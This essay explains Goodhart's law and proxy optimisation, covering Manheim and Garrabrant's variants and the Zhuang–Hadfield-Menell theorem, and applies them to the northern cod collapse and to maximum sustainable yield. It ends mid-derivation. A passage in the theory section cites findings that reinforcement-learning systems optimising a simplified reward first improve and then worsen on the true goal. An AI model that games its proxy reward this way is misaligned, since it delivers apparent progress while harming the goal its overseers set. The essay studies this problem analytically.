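# When algorithms maximise a proxy: cases from natural resources and markets, and the argument for human judgement

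## Proxies, goals and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Governments track gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare, and universities count citations because judging research takes time and expertise. Computers depend on proxies even more than people do, because a program can only maximise something that somebody has expressed as a number. Programs now set fishing quotas, execute trades, recommend rents and help to issue carbon credits, each working towards such a number. A proxy becomes a problem when it keeps improving while the goal behind it stands still or gets worse.

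Suppose a woman who wants to be healthier buys a step counter. Her goal is health, and the proxy is her daily step count. Her employer then offers a bonus for every thousand steps, and she installs an app that plans her day to make the count as high as possible. The count is now also an objective, the quantity that designers build or train an algorithm to maximise or bring to a target value. Here the proxy and the objective are the same number, but she could have checked the count for years without anyone maximising it.

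Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a process searches for actions that raise the proxy. A glance at the counter in the evening exerts very little. The bonus exerts more, and the app exerts more still because it can compare thousands of possible days. Her step count rises with the pressure, whether or not the extra steps are good for her. Under light pressure she walks to work, which is good for her. Under heavier pressure she gives up swimming and sleeps less so that she can pace the hall, and under even more pressure she clips the counter to the dog.

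### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known name for this pattern, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the quantity of money. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several measures of the money in an economy) whose past relationship with nominal incomes looked steadiest. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the swings in interest rates would have disturbed any of them, but the damage looked worst for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line"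 and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The Lucas critique in economics is a similar but more formal idea. It holds that people change their behaviour when the rules they live under change. Goodhart thinks his own version is slightly broader because it also covers the authorities. Officials who have announced a target want to claim success, so they may change their own behaviour, or do nothing when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the figure.

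Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar law by studying social programmes: the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks Campbell probably stated the idea first. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart's Law* that she was writing in 1997 about examination performance. Her wording is stronger than Goodhart's because it drops his "tend to".

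### Four mechanisms

None of these formulations explains why the relationship between proxy and goal breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. It uses "regulator" for whoever acts on the proxy, such as a government, a teacher or a programmer.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. A proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but the best players are unlikely to be the very tallest people. If the goal and the noise vary by the same amount and both follow a bell curve, someone who scores ten points above average on the proxy will on average be only five points above average on the goal. Every inexact measure has this problem. In its simple form it is fairly mild, because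 selecting on the proxy still helps, though by less than the scores suggest. It may explain some of what Goodhart observed. A central bank that picks the monetary aggregate with the best record is partly selecting for luck, so it should expect a worse record afterwards even if nobody reacts to the target.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may track the damage a wind can do up to the gauge's design limit but read too low in stronger winds. Sometimes the regulator's formula was too simple from the start, like a straight line drawn through a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the formula was correct for the observed range, but a different process takes over beyond it.

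Causal Goodhart requires somebody to intervene. Pupils who sit at the front of a class typically get better marks because keen pupils choose those seats. If a teacher moves the weakest pupils to the front row, the link between seat and marks disappears, since moving pupils forward does not make them keen. Better understanding does not always prevent this. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a sound model of wind speeds to place windmills, which then change the wind.

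Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. If the same teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on seat position, pupils will compete for the front row and learn no more than before. Campbell's law best fits this kind of case. When the regulator's own reward creates the motive, the result is usually called the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

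The four often occur together, but it helps to distinguish them because a remedy for one may not work for another. For example, more data will improve a formula that fails at the extremes, but it will not stop pupils who know the rules from exploiting them.

### The case for a single mechanism

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that all these failures share one mechanism. Their first example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared bubonic plague paid rat catchers for every corpse. Deliveries rose exponentially, but the rats underground seemed unaffected. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead and opened the scheme to everybody. Soon people noticed rats without tails, perhaps left alive to breed more, and some residents started farming rats. When the officials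 ended the programme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the city's rat population surged.

In John and colleagues' terms, a regulator with a goal uses a proxy to reward or select agents. They hold that a pressure towards failure arises whenever two conditions are met. First, the proxy must have consequences for the agents, so that a higher score earns money, survival or some other advantage. Second, the system must be complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do little or nothing for the goal. A search for high scores will sooner or later find those ways, and they are often easier than the honest ones, as breeding a rat for a bounty is easier than hunting one in a sewer.

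A proxy can diverge from its goal without anyone intending it. John and colleagues apply the same scheme to addictive drugs, which raise the dopamine signal that the brain uses as a rough measure of value, and to peacocks, whose plumage peahens use as a proxy for the quality of offspring when choosing a mate. A program can likewise find the gap between proxy and goal without any intent to deceive, by trying many actions and keeping those that score well.

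John and colleagues think that even a careful regulator can rarely choose a perfect proxy. A regulator can only reward what it can observe, and Hanoi had no way to run a continuous census of rats. Regulators also cannot foresee every future circumstance, and to choose among options they must rank them, which reduces many considerations to a single scale. Braganza (2022) describes a further constraint, time, in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*. A journal editor, for example, would like to know whether a finding will replicate before accepting the paper, but that information does not yet exist.

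A proxy can keep working despite pressure towards failure. When teachers inflate grades, universities can raise the grade they require, and grades may still distinguish strong pupils from weak ones. Some animal signals cannot be faked because they are physically tied to the quality they advertise. Pressure on the regulator also helps. A company that rewards the wrong thing may lose out to competitors, whereas a public institution with no rival can keep a bad measure for a long time.

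This probably establishes less unity than the claim suggests. John and colleagues concede that they do not know what a formal model of their mechanism would look like, and that nobody has rigorously tested the link between complexity and failure. Their scheme fits adversarial and causal cases well, but it fits regressional cases only weakly, by counting random noise as another cause of a high score. They also use "proxy failure" for any divergence of proxy from goal, including harmless ones. The stricter sense, in which pushing the proxy further leads to worse results on the goal, needs a separate argument, which a simple mathematical model provides.

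### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of features that a person values. True value rises with every feature. The person cannot write down the full list, so the machine receives a proxy that rises with some of the features and does not depend on the rest. Each feature has a lowest possible level.

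The features all draw on a shared, limited resource. Every feature uses some of it, more of any feature uses more, and the total used may not exceed a fixed limit. The machine changes the world step by step, staying within that limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model makes no assumption about which steps the machine takes to get there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of these four features. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the features' squares is capped at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation,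 true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. They repeated the simulation with every possible pair of features as the proxy, and each time the site ended up worse than at the start.

This is based on a theorem, provable in a few lines, that if the process settles at some state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there.

1. Suppose that the process has settled, and that some omitted feature k still stands above its floor.
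2. Lower k by a small amount. The proxy does not change, because k plays no part in it.
3. The total cost falls, because every feature uses up some of the budget.
4. Spend the saving on a small increase in some feature j that the proxy does include. The new state is affordable, and its proxy score is higher.
5. So the earlier state did not maximise the proxy, which contradicts the supposition that the process had settled there.

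This argument does not refer to true value. Feature k falls only because it takes up resources that could raise the score. The woman with the step counter has 24 hours in a day, and an hour of sleep adds no steps, so an app that maximises steps will take that hour from her sleep. The argument depends on the features sharing a budget. If keeping some omitted feature used none of that budget, lowering it would free nothing, and the argument would give no reason for it to fall.

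The theorem also explains why proxy and goal often correlate until the proxy is heavily optimised, which the four mechanisms leave open. In ordinary conditions, nobody has yet traded one off against the other. Heavy optimisation increases the proxy at the goal's expense wherever possible, so the correlation breaks down.

Maximising an incomplete proxy is not always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the end state "may not even be suboptimal", and a small case from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows why. Let true value be x + 2y, let the budget require x + y ≤ 5, and let the proxy be y alone. Maximising y drives x down to its floor of 0 and takes y up to 5, for a true value of 10, which is the highest the budget allows. Leaving x out of the proxy does no harm here because each unit of the budget adds more true value when spent on y than on x.

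### A worked example

Neth, a philosopher, uses another two-feature example to find out when harm does follow. Call the features happiness, x, and beauty, y. True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Because of the powers of two, each further unit of a feature takes twice as much of the resources as the one before. The best feasible state divides the resources evenly, at x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. By the theorem, y must end at 0. Since 2^0 uses up 1, that leaves 2^x ≤ 19, and x stops at log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25. The final true value is therefore also about 4.25.

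Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. True value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the community starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). In the second case, the community gains from maximising the proxy even though the proxy ignores beauty.

The end point is fixed, but the route is not. One natural route from (3, 3) uses up the unspent budget first and begins to sacrifice beauty only when the budget runs out:

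| Happiness x (the proxy) | Beauty y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true value, which comes close to the best attainable. After that, each further gain in happiness requires a larger sacrifice of beauty. At (4, 2), a small gain in happiness requires giving up four times as much beauty, and over the last quarter-unit of happiness the community loses two units of beauty. This also happens when the community starts from (2, 2). Happiness can rise to 4 before beauty has to fall, which lifts true value to 6, but the remaining increase in happiness wipes out nearly all of that gain. So even the start that shows a net benefit includes a long stretch where more of the proxy means less of the goal.

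### When maximising a proxy does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a general condition that separates harmful cases from harmless ones, and Neth calls the one they proposed Compactness. It requires that for every level of true value, however low, the set of states that respect the budget and reach at least that level is closed and bounded, ignoring the floors for now. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or make true value low. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, since each further unit of a feature then adds less value for the resources it takes.

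They prove that Compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is dangerous in this sense: for any level of true value, however low, maximising the proxy will bring true value to that level or below if the floor under an omitted feature is low enough. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness. If the floor under beauty is moved from 0 to −10, maximising happiness leads to a true value of about −5.7, because happiness (x) can never exceed 4.32, however far beauty (y) falls.

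Neth objects that Compactness is too weak. The theorem's conclusion depends on the proviso about the floor, and the theorem does not guarantee that real floors are as low as the proviso requires. In his example, the floor is 0 and Compactness holds, yet the community that starts from (2, 2) ends up better off because of the floor.

He also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. If value can never drop below some level, then every affordable state reaches that level, and the set of affordable states stretches downwards without end once the floors are set aside. Yet a limit to how bad things can get hardly makes a proxy safe. Neth takes the same example and passes x + y through an S-shaped function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, but every state keeps its place in the ranking, the best state is still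 (3.32, 3.32), and maximising x still ends in the same bad corner. This second objection seems right to me, because a condition that stops holding when somebody merely relabels the scale has not identified the source of the problem.

Neth offers two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds if, in every attainable state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Together with the theorem, this means that maximising the proxy never reaches the best attainable state. He compares it to bargaining over a fixed sum, where a good settlement would not leave every absent party with nothing. The condition is plausible and its consequence is modest, since few policies reach the best attainable state. The example that starts from (2, 2) satisfies Minimal Balance, and maximising the proxy there is still better than doing nothing.

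Actual Balance compares the outcome with the present. It holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than if nobody had started. The condition holds from (3, 3), because the total without beauty cannot exceed 4.25 and the community already has 6. It fails from (2, 2), because the community has only 4. Neth's own example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant, but if its papers have some significance now, no number of worthless ones would make up for losing that significance.

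These conditions also assume less about true value. Compactness requires a numerical scale, fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only agreement about which states are best. The weaker assumptions are an advantage because people usually use a proxy when they cannot put a number on the goal itself.

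Actual Balance arguably comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. The theorem shows that omitted features end at their floors, and the condition then amounts to saying that this would be worse than the present. The condition is still useful because it turns a general suspicion of metrics into something one can check case by case: which valued thing the proxy leaves out, whether it competes for the same resources, how far it can fall, and whether the present is good enough to be worth protecting.

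Neth also measures the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best attainable state and the state that maximises the proxy, about 2.4 in the example from either starting state. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the state that maximises the proxy. It is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Finding out and pursuing the true goal is worthwhile if the effort and resources it takes are worth less than the ideal proxy loss. If they are worth more, the proxy may be the better choice.

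These results all concern the end of the process, and the model doesn't show how soon that comes. An optimiser that stops early may never reach the harmful stretch, and outside events may keep the process from settling. The model also leaves out uncertainty and people who react strategically, such as the pupils racing for the front row. Some evidence suggests that the rise and fall is not just an artefact of toy examples. Neth cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who in 2023 found similar curves in reinforcement learning, where a program is trained by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The curves appeared when the reward came from a simplified stand-in for the real one.

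It is also hard to notice when true value starts to fall. In the table, x rises at every step, so an observer who sees only the proxy finds steady progress even as true value drops from 6.58 to 4.25. Neth considers an observer who cannot measure true value but has a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse. Even that is a lot to expect, because the effects may arrive late. When things do get worse, the cause may be a natural disaster or a hostile party while increasing the proxy is still doing some good, and the observer has no simple way to tell.

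## Northern cod: catch rates as a measure of fish in the sea

Fisheries officials can't count all the cod in an ocean, so they judge the stock by things they can measure. In the 1980s, Canadian officials decided each year how much northern cod to let boats catch off Newfoundland and Labrador. They wanted a stock that would support the fishery indefinitely, and one of their proxies for its size was how quickly offshore trawlers filled their nets. These catch rates stayed high as the cod became scarce. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work, and it did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024.

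Northern cod once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Foreign fleets took most of that catch. The stock then declined until the late 1970s. Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and planned for a recovery, and the stock did begin to recover.

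### From catch records to a quota

Government biologists began with each year's catch, sorted by age. Cod born in the same year form a year class. Once a class has passed through the fishery, biologists can reconstruct its original size by adding up the fish caught, plus an allowance for those that died of other causes. This method, sequential population analysis, works well for old year classes but badly for young ones, because most of the young fish are still in the water. Next year's quota depends heavily on these young fish.

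To estimate the stock in recent years, the biologists needed an outside index that rose and fell with it. They had one from a research vessel, which trawled at randomly chosen positions each autumn, and another from the offshore trawlers' records of catches and hours fished. The biologists adjusted the model until its recent stock sizes fitted these indices as closely as possible. They then applied a fixed fishing rate, which for northern cod meant taking about a fifth of the fishable stock each year. The fisheries minister received the result as advice and set the quota.

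Any error in the stock estimate caused a proportional error in the recommended quota. If the estimate was twice the true stock, a quota meant to be a fifth of the stock was actually two-fifths.

### What a catch rate measures

Catch per unit of effort, or the catch rate, is the amount of fish caught divided by the effort spent catching it, for example tonnes per hour of trawling. Maunder and Punt (2004) give the assumption that makes it a proxy for abundance. At small spatial scales,

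C = qEN,

where C is the catch, E the effort, N the density of fish, and q the fraction of the fish that one unit of effort captures. Dividing by effort and applying the same idea to a whole stock with biomass B gives

catch rate = qB.

If q stays constant, halving the stock halves the catch rate.

In practice q varies from boat to boat. Suppose one skipper lands one tonne an hour and another lands three. If the first skipper's share of the hours fished falls from 80 to 20 per cent, the fleet's average rises from 1.4 to 2.6 tonnes an hour, even though there are no more fish in the sea. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, note that total catch divided by total effort is most appropriate when vessel, gear, area and season have no significant effect. Statisticians can correct for such effects where they have records of them.

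It is harder to correct for a q that depends on the number of fish. Fisheries scientists often describe that case with a power curve:

catch rate = qB^β.

The catch rate is proportional to the stock when β equals 1. When β is below 1, the catch rate falls proportionally less than the stock, a pattern called hyperstability. With β = 0.5, the catch rate is proportional to the square root of the stock, so if the stock falls to a quarter of its earlier size, the catch rate falls only to half.

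The table shows what happens if a manager wrongly assumes that the catch rate is proportional to the stock and sets each quota at a fifth of the stock estimated this way.

| Stock left | Catch rate, β = 0.7 | Catch rate, β = 0.5 | Share of the real stock that the quota takes, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 62% | 71% | 28% |
| 25% | 38% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 32% | 63% |
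| 4% | 11% | 20% | 100% |

The stock falls faster than the quota, so the boats take a growing share of the remaining fish, even though the manager cuts the quota at every step and appears to be responding to the decline. If s is the fraction of the stock left, that share is 0.2 × s^(β−1), which grows as s shrinks whenever β is below 1. The real assessments were less exposed to this problem because they also used the research survey.

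In *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001) tested the assumption by comparing 297 series of commercial catch rates with research trawl surveys. The average β for the groups of fish they examined lay between 0.64 and 0.75. Cod came closest to proportionality, but about three-quarters of its estimated distribution of β still lay below 1. Hyperstability is therefore common, though usually milder than in the square-root example.

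### Why the catch rates held up

Cod thin out unevenly. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, sorted the research vessel's tows by how much cod each caught. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of tows with less than 100 kilograms rose from 76 to 97 per cent, and the share with 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 per cent. But the share with more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 per cent until 1992, then fell to zero.

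Hutchings explains this by proposing that cod form a small, constant number of dense groups, each of which draws new fish from the more sparsely populated water around it. As the stock shrinks, the surrounding water empties while the dense groups remain. A vessel that tows at random positions will mostly record the decline in the surrounding water. A trawler with sonar, a radio and an experienced skipper will go to the dense groups, where fishing is about as good as before, so each hour of trawling removes a larger fraction of the remaining stock.

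In some places the catch rate even rose. In *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod*, Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) found that all fishery, acoustic and trawl survey indices increased in the south while the stock as a whole declined. Rose and Kulka had called this crowding hyperaggregation in a 1999 paper on how catch per unit of effort rose as northern cod declined. No β between 0 and 1 describes this pattern, because the proxy and the stock moved in opposite directions.

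Something similar happened later in the Gulf of Maine, where cod gathered to feed on sand lance, a small fish. The stock area covers more than 52,000 square kilometres, but the share of the cod catch taken from one square of about 260 square kilometres rose from 12 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2010. Landings per unit of effort also rose over that period.

This is partly extremal Goodhart, as described in the previous section, since a relationship that may hold while cod are widespread changes when they are few. The skippers whose catch rates were used supplied the optimisation pressure. They earned more when those rates were higher and searched for fish accordingly, and they did not need to mislead anyone to keep the rates up.

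### The overestimate and the quotas

In spring 1987, the government's scientific committee calculated that the fixed fishing rate would allow a catch of 266,000 tonnes in 1988. By autumn 1988, it was clear that the committee had overestimated the stock. A new assessment in early 1989 used the latest data and a different way of fitting the model, and the same fishing rate implied a catch of only 125,000 tonnes for 1989. The estimate of the fishable stock must therefore have dropped by roughly half.

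The government set the 1989 quota at 235,000 tonnes. If 125,000 tonnes was about a fifth of the stock, this quota allowed boats to take nearly two-fifths. The government still allowed a catch of about 190,000 tonnes in 1991, then closed the fishery in 1992. The spawning stock reached its lowest recorded level in 1995.

In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, Shelton (2005) tested the view, now held by many people, that biologists trusted commercial catch rates too much and wrongly assumed they were proportional to abundance. He tried other relationships between catch rate and stock size, then re-estimated the past stock from research surveys alone and compared the results. He found that the commercial data had contributed to the overestimates in some years, but found no evidence that the assumption of proportionality was a significant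 factor in the collapse.

This finding rules out the simplest explanation, that one wrong exponent destroyed the fishery. It does not make the catch rate a good proxy, and it leaves open other sources of error. Surveys are noisy, and a few large tows can dominate their averages. The catch figures used in the model were also too low, because boats did not report everything they caught. Above all, the scientists had recognised the overestimate by early 1989, but the quota for that year was still nearly double what the corrected assessment implied, so a better index would have helped only if the minister had acted on it.

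### The cold-water explanation

The collapse coincided with unusually cold water off Newfoundland and Labrador, and some people suspected that the cold had killed the cod or driven them away. Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) observe that this idea was partly hopeful, because it would have made nature responsible. They report that the cold water was patchy at finer scales and that, even at its greatest extent, it left vast areas suitable for cod. They side with analysts such as Hutchings and Myers, who concluded in 1994 that overfishing alone best explained the collapse.

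If the environment had caused the collapse, one might expect too few young fish to have replaced the old. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, looked for this in 20 cod stocks. They found that poor juvenile survival had not preceded the years with the fewest spawners, but that fishing mortality had been very high in the years before each collapse. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?* (1997), they examined six Canadian populations and detected no drop in the number of young fish joining the stock. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a fall of 20 per cent. Other scientists disagree, and attribute the start of the decline to weak year classes and slow growth in the 1980s. They also point out that cod declined across much of the north-west Atlantic at about the same time, which suggests a common environmental cause.

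The indices missed a long decline if fishing had been reducing the stock steadily since the mid-1980s, but there was less for them to miss if most of the cod died suddenly around 1991. Assessment biologists at first favoured a sudden rise in natural mortality, meaning deaths from anything except fishing, as the explanation. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse of northern cod?*, questioned an assumption behind this conclusion, that the survey's errors for different ages and years were independent. If one survey overcounts every age at once, the lower count the following year can look like a mass death. Their own analysis did not support a sudden increase in natural mortality, and it suggested that fishing alone was heavy enough to cause the collapse.

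The government's present model includes natural deaths again. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. These are exponential rates, so about two-thirds of the fish survive a year at 0.4, and only about 8 per cent do at 2.5. The department links the collapse of the wider ecosystem to both extreme cold and overfishing, and notes that capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. A model cannot easily distinguish a cod that starved from one that a crew caught and threw back without recording it, so such estimates need care, although the department's model does allow for incomplete catch reports.

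Cold and overfishing may also have worked together. Hamilton and Haedrich mention that cold water could have concentrated the cod and made them easier to catch. Rose and colleagues argue that cod did move south, citing evidence that cod caught there in the early 1990s could produce as much natural antifreeze as cod from the north and had similar numbers of vertebrae. They attribute the move to climate, capelin and the long-term effects of fishing on cod behaviour, and think it exposed the fish to both Canadian and foreign fleets. Hutchings, by contrast, found no shift in distribution and named excessive fishing as the only significant cause of the collapse. In Rose and colleagues' account, the environment contributed by crowding the fish together, which also kept catch rates high.

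### The warnings

Inshore fishers had noticed that something was wrong. They worked from small boats with traps and gillnets, which stay in one place, so they could not follow the dense groups of cod offshore as the trawlers did. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics* records their reports that catch rates fell by 40 per cent in traps and 75 per cent in gillnets over the 12 years before the closure. The declines would probably have been steeper if the fishers had not also used finer mesh and bigger traps and left their nets in the water longer during those years.

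The inshore fishers' evidence had weaknesses too. The number of cod that come inshore in summer depends partly on water temperature, so a run of poor seasons might mean only that the fish had stayed in deeper water. Few small boats recorded their fishing effort in a form the model could use. The fishers also had a stake in the answer, since they competed with the offshore trawlers for the same fish.

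In 1986 the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association commissioned three biologists at Memorial University, Derek Keats, Don Steele and John Green, to review the assessments. They concluded that the government had overestimated the stock and that offshore fishing was reducing the inshore catch. The minister responded with a task group under the American fisheries scientist Lee Alverson, which reported in 1987. It agreed that some estimates had been too high but held that the stock had grown since 1977, and it partly blamed environmental conditions for the poor inshore catches. After the revision of 1989, the government appointed another panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University. In 1990 it reported that fishing had been far heavier than intended and recommended lowering the fishing rate.

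By then there was little scientific doubt that the quota was too high, but a cut would immediately hurt the fish plants and trawler crews that depended on it. Many fishers had few other prospects. *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), Probe International's polemic against political control of the fishery, cites a 1997 official audit that found 83 per cent of the province's fishermen had not finished secondary school. The benefits of a cut were uncertain and years away. Earlier, a minister who wanted to avoid a cut could also cite his own scientists' estimates, which were still high.

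Political pressure may have affected the science as well as the quotas. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, recalls "tenuous hypotheses" about the cod's collapse and recovery, and says they raised troubling questions about political influence on scientific advice. He is a party to this dispute, having argued throughout that overfishing caused the collapse, but his account fits Goodhart's remark that authorities with a target to defend may change their own behaviour.

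### Reopening the fishery

Fisheries and Oceans Canada now judges the stock by the ratio of its spawning biomass to a limit, below which the stock is in the Critical Zone. In 2023 the department extended its model back from 1983 to 1954 and lowered the limit. According to its 2024 assessment, the old limit was roughly 40 per cent higher than the new one, while the estimates of stock size since 1983 stayed largely the same. Under the new limit, the stock had been out of the Critical Zone since 2016. The government lifted the moratorium in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, and SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* reports that it raised the quota to 38,000 tonnes in 2025.

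The 2026 assessment puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 423,000 to 696,000. This estimate is 2.3 times the limit, but less than the catch of 1968. The department gives a 70 per cent probability that the stock is in the Healthy Zone, its highest category.

Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* objects that the new status comes largely from changed benchmarks and revised estimates, and that the amount of cod has not meaningfully increased. The second claim looks too strong, since the department's estimates nearly double, from 284,000 tonnes in 2022 to 542,000 tonnes in 2026. The department itself supports the first claim, writing that the perceived status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass justifies. The union FFAW-Unifor (2026) welcomed the result and said harvesters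 had been reporting signs of rebuilding for years. Fishers were right about the decline when officials doubted them, but this time their observations also support a larger quota for themselves.

The assessment no longer uses commercial catch rates as an index of abundance. Its inputs include the research survey, landings sorted by age, data on capelin, and an inshore "sentinel" survey that has run since 1995. Different measures still conflict. Catches have risen, but fishers have returned fewer tags from marked cod than the department expected. This would suggest that fishing removes a smaller share of the stock than the surveys and reported catches indicate. The department does not yet know why the returns are low, and has left out tag data from 2020 onwards to stabilise the model. The 2025 research survey was also incomplete.

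In June 2026 the government raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) describes this as part of a total harvest rate of 12 per cent. Twelve per cent of the spawning stock would be about 65,000 tonnes. The closest case in the assessment's projections is annual removals of 64,301 tonnes. For that case, the department estimates a 44 per cent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5 per cent chance that it will be back in the Critical Zone.

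## Fishing quotas set by formula and by machine learning

In 1989 Canada's fisheries minister had a corrected estimate of the northern cod stock and still set a quota nearly twice what it implied. One way to prevent such decisions is to agree in advance on a formula that converts each year's estimate into a catch limit. People still have to choose the formula's aim, and since about 1950 the usual choice has been the largest catch that a stock can supply year after year.

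### Maximum sustainable yield

The standard derivation starts from logistic growth, a simple model in which a stock of X tonnes grows each year by

rX(1 − X/K).

K is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unfished stock stops growing because food or space runs out. r is the growth rate of a very small stock, with plenty of both. The stock adds few tonnes a year when it is small, because there are few fish to breed, or when it is near K, because it is crowded. Growth is fastest in between, where the slope of the growth curve, r(1 − 2X/K), is zero. This happens when the stock size, X, is K/2, and the formula then gives growth of rK/4. If boats catch exactly that much every year, the stock stays at K/2. This catch is the maximum sustainable yield. For K = 100,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, it is 10,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 50,000 tonnes.

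A quota fixed at 10,000 tonnes is nevertheless risky. Suppose a bad winter reduces the stock to 45,000 tonnes. It then grows by only 9,900 tonnes a year, so a catch of 10,000 shrinks it further, which lowers growth again, and the stock eventually disappears unless someone cuts the quota. A fixed fishing rate is safer. The rate that gives the maximum yield is r/2, which is 20 per cent a year in this example. At 45,000 tonnes, that rate gives a catch of 9,000 tonnes, which is less than the stock's growth, so the stock recovers.

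But a fixed rate is only as good as the estimate of r. If r is really 0.2 and managers believe it is 0.4, their rate of 20 per cent removes fish as fast as even an uncrowded stock can replace them, and the stock shrinks towards zero. Many managers therefore leave a margin. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) reports that in most US fisheries the catch limit is below the level that would give the maximum yield, for example at 80 per cent of it. In the example above, that margin would lower the rate to 16 per cent and save the stock, though only a fifth of K would remain.

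Finley and Oreskes (2013), in *Maximum sustained yield*, argue that the US State Department used maximum sustainable yield as a foreign policy tool between 1949 and 1958. The department feared that countries that could restrict fishing in their waters might then restrict passage through them. It published the policy in its own Bulletin, without formal references, and negotiated several fisheries treaties around it in 1949. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues credit two later papers, one by an ecologist and one by an economist, with introducing the idea in 1954.

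Finley, a historian, objects mainly that the treaties made the maximum a goal. They treated uncaught surplus as waste, which encouraged countries to fish more. Some biologists came to similar conclusions. The fisheries scientist Peter Larkin published an "epitaph" for the concept in 1977, and Current Affairs' *'Sustainable Fishing' is a Lie* quotes a later verdict by Sidney Holt, a founder of the field, that it "enthrones and institutionalizes greed". Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused*, blame the way people used it. The algebra partly supports this view. A manager who aims for exactly K/2 will often end up below it, but treating K/2 as a lower limit leaves room for bad years and bad estimates.

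### Clark's extinction result

Maximum sustainable yield takes no account of when the catch arrives. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark worked out what a profit-maximising owner of a stock would do instead. Assume that the owner can catch fish at no cost, sells them at a fixed price, and discounts future income at a rate of δ a year, the return available on other investments. An extra tonne left in the water adds r(1 − 2X/K) tonnes to next year's growth. An extra tonne sold today earns δ. The owner gains by fishing the stock down until the two returns are equal:

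r(1 − 2X/K) = δ, so X = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

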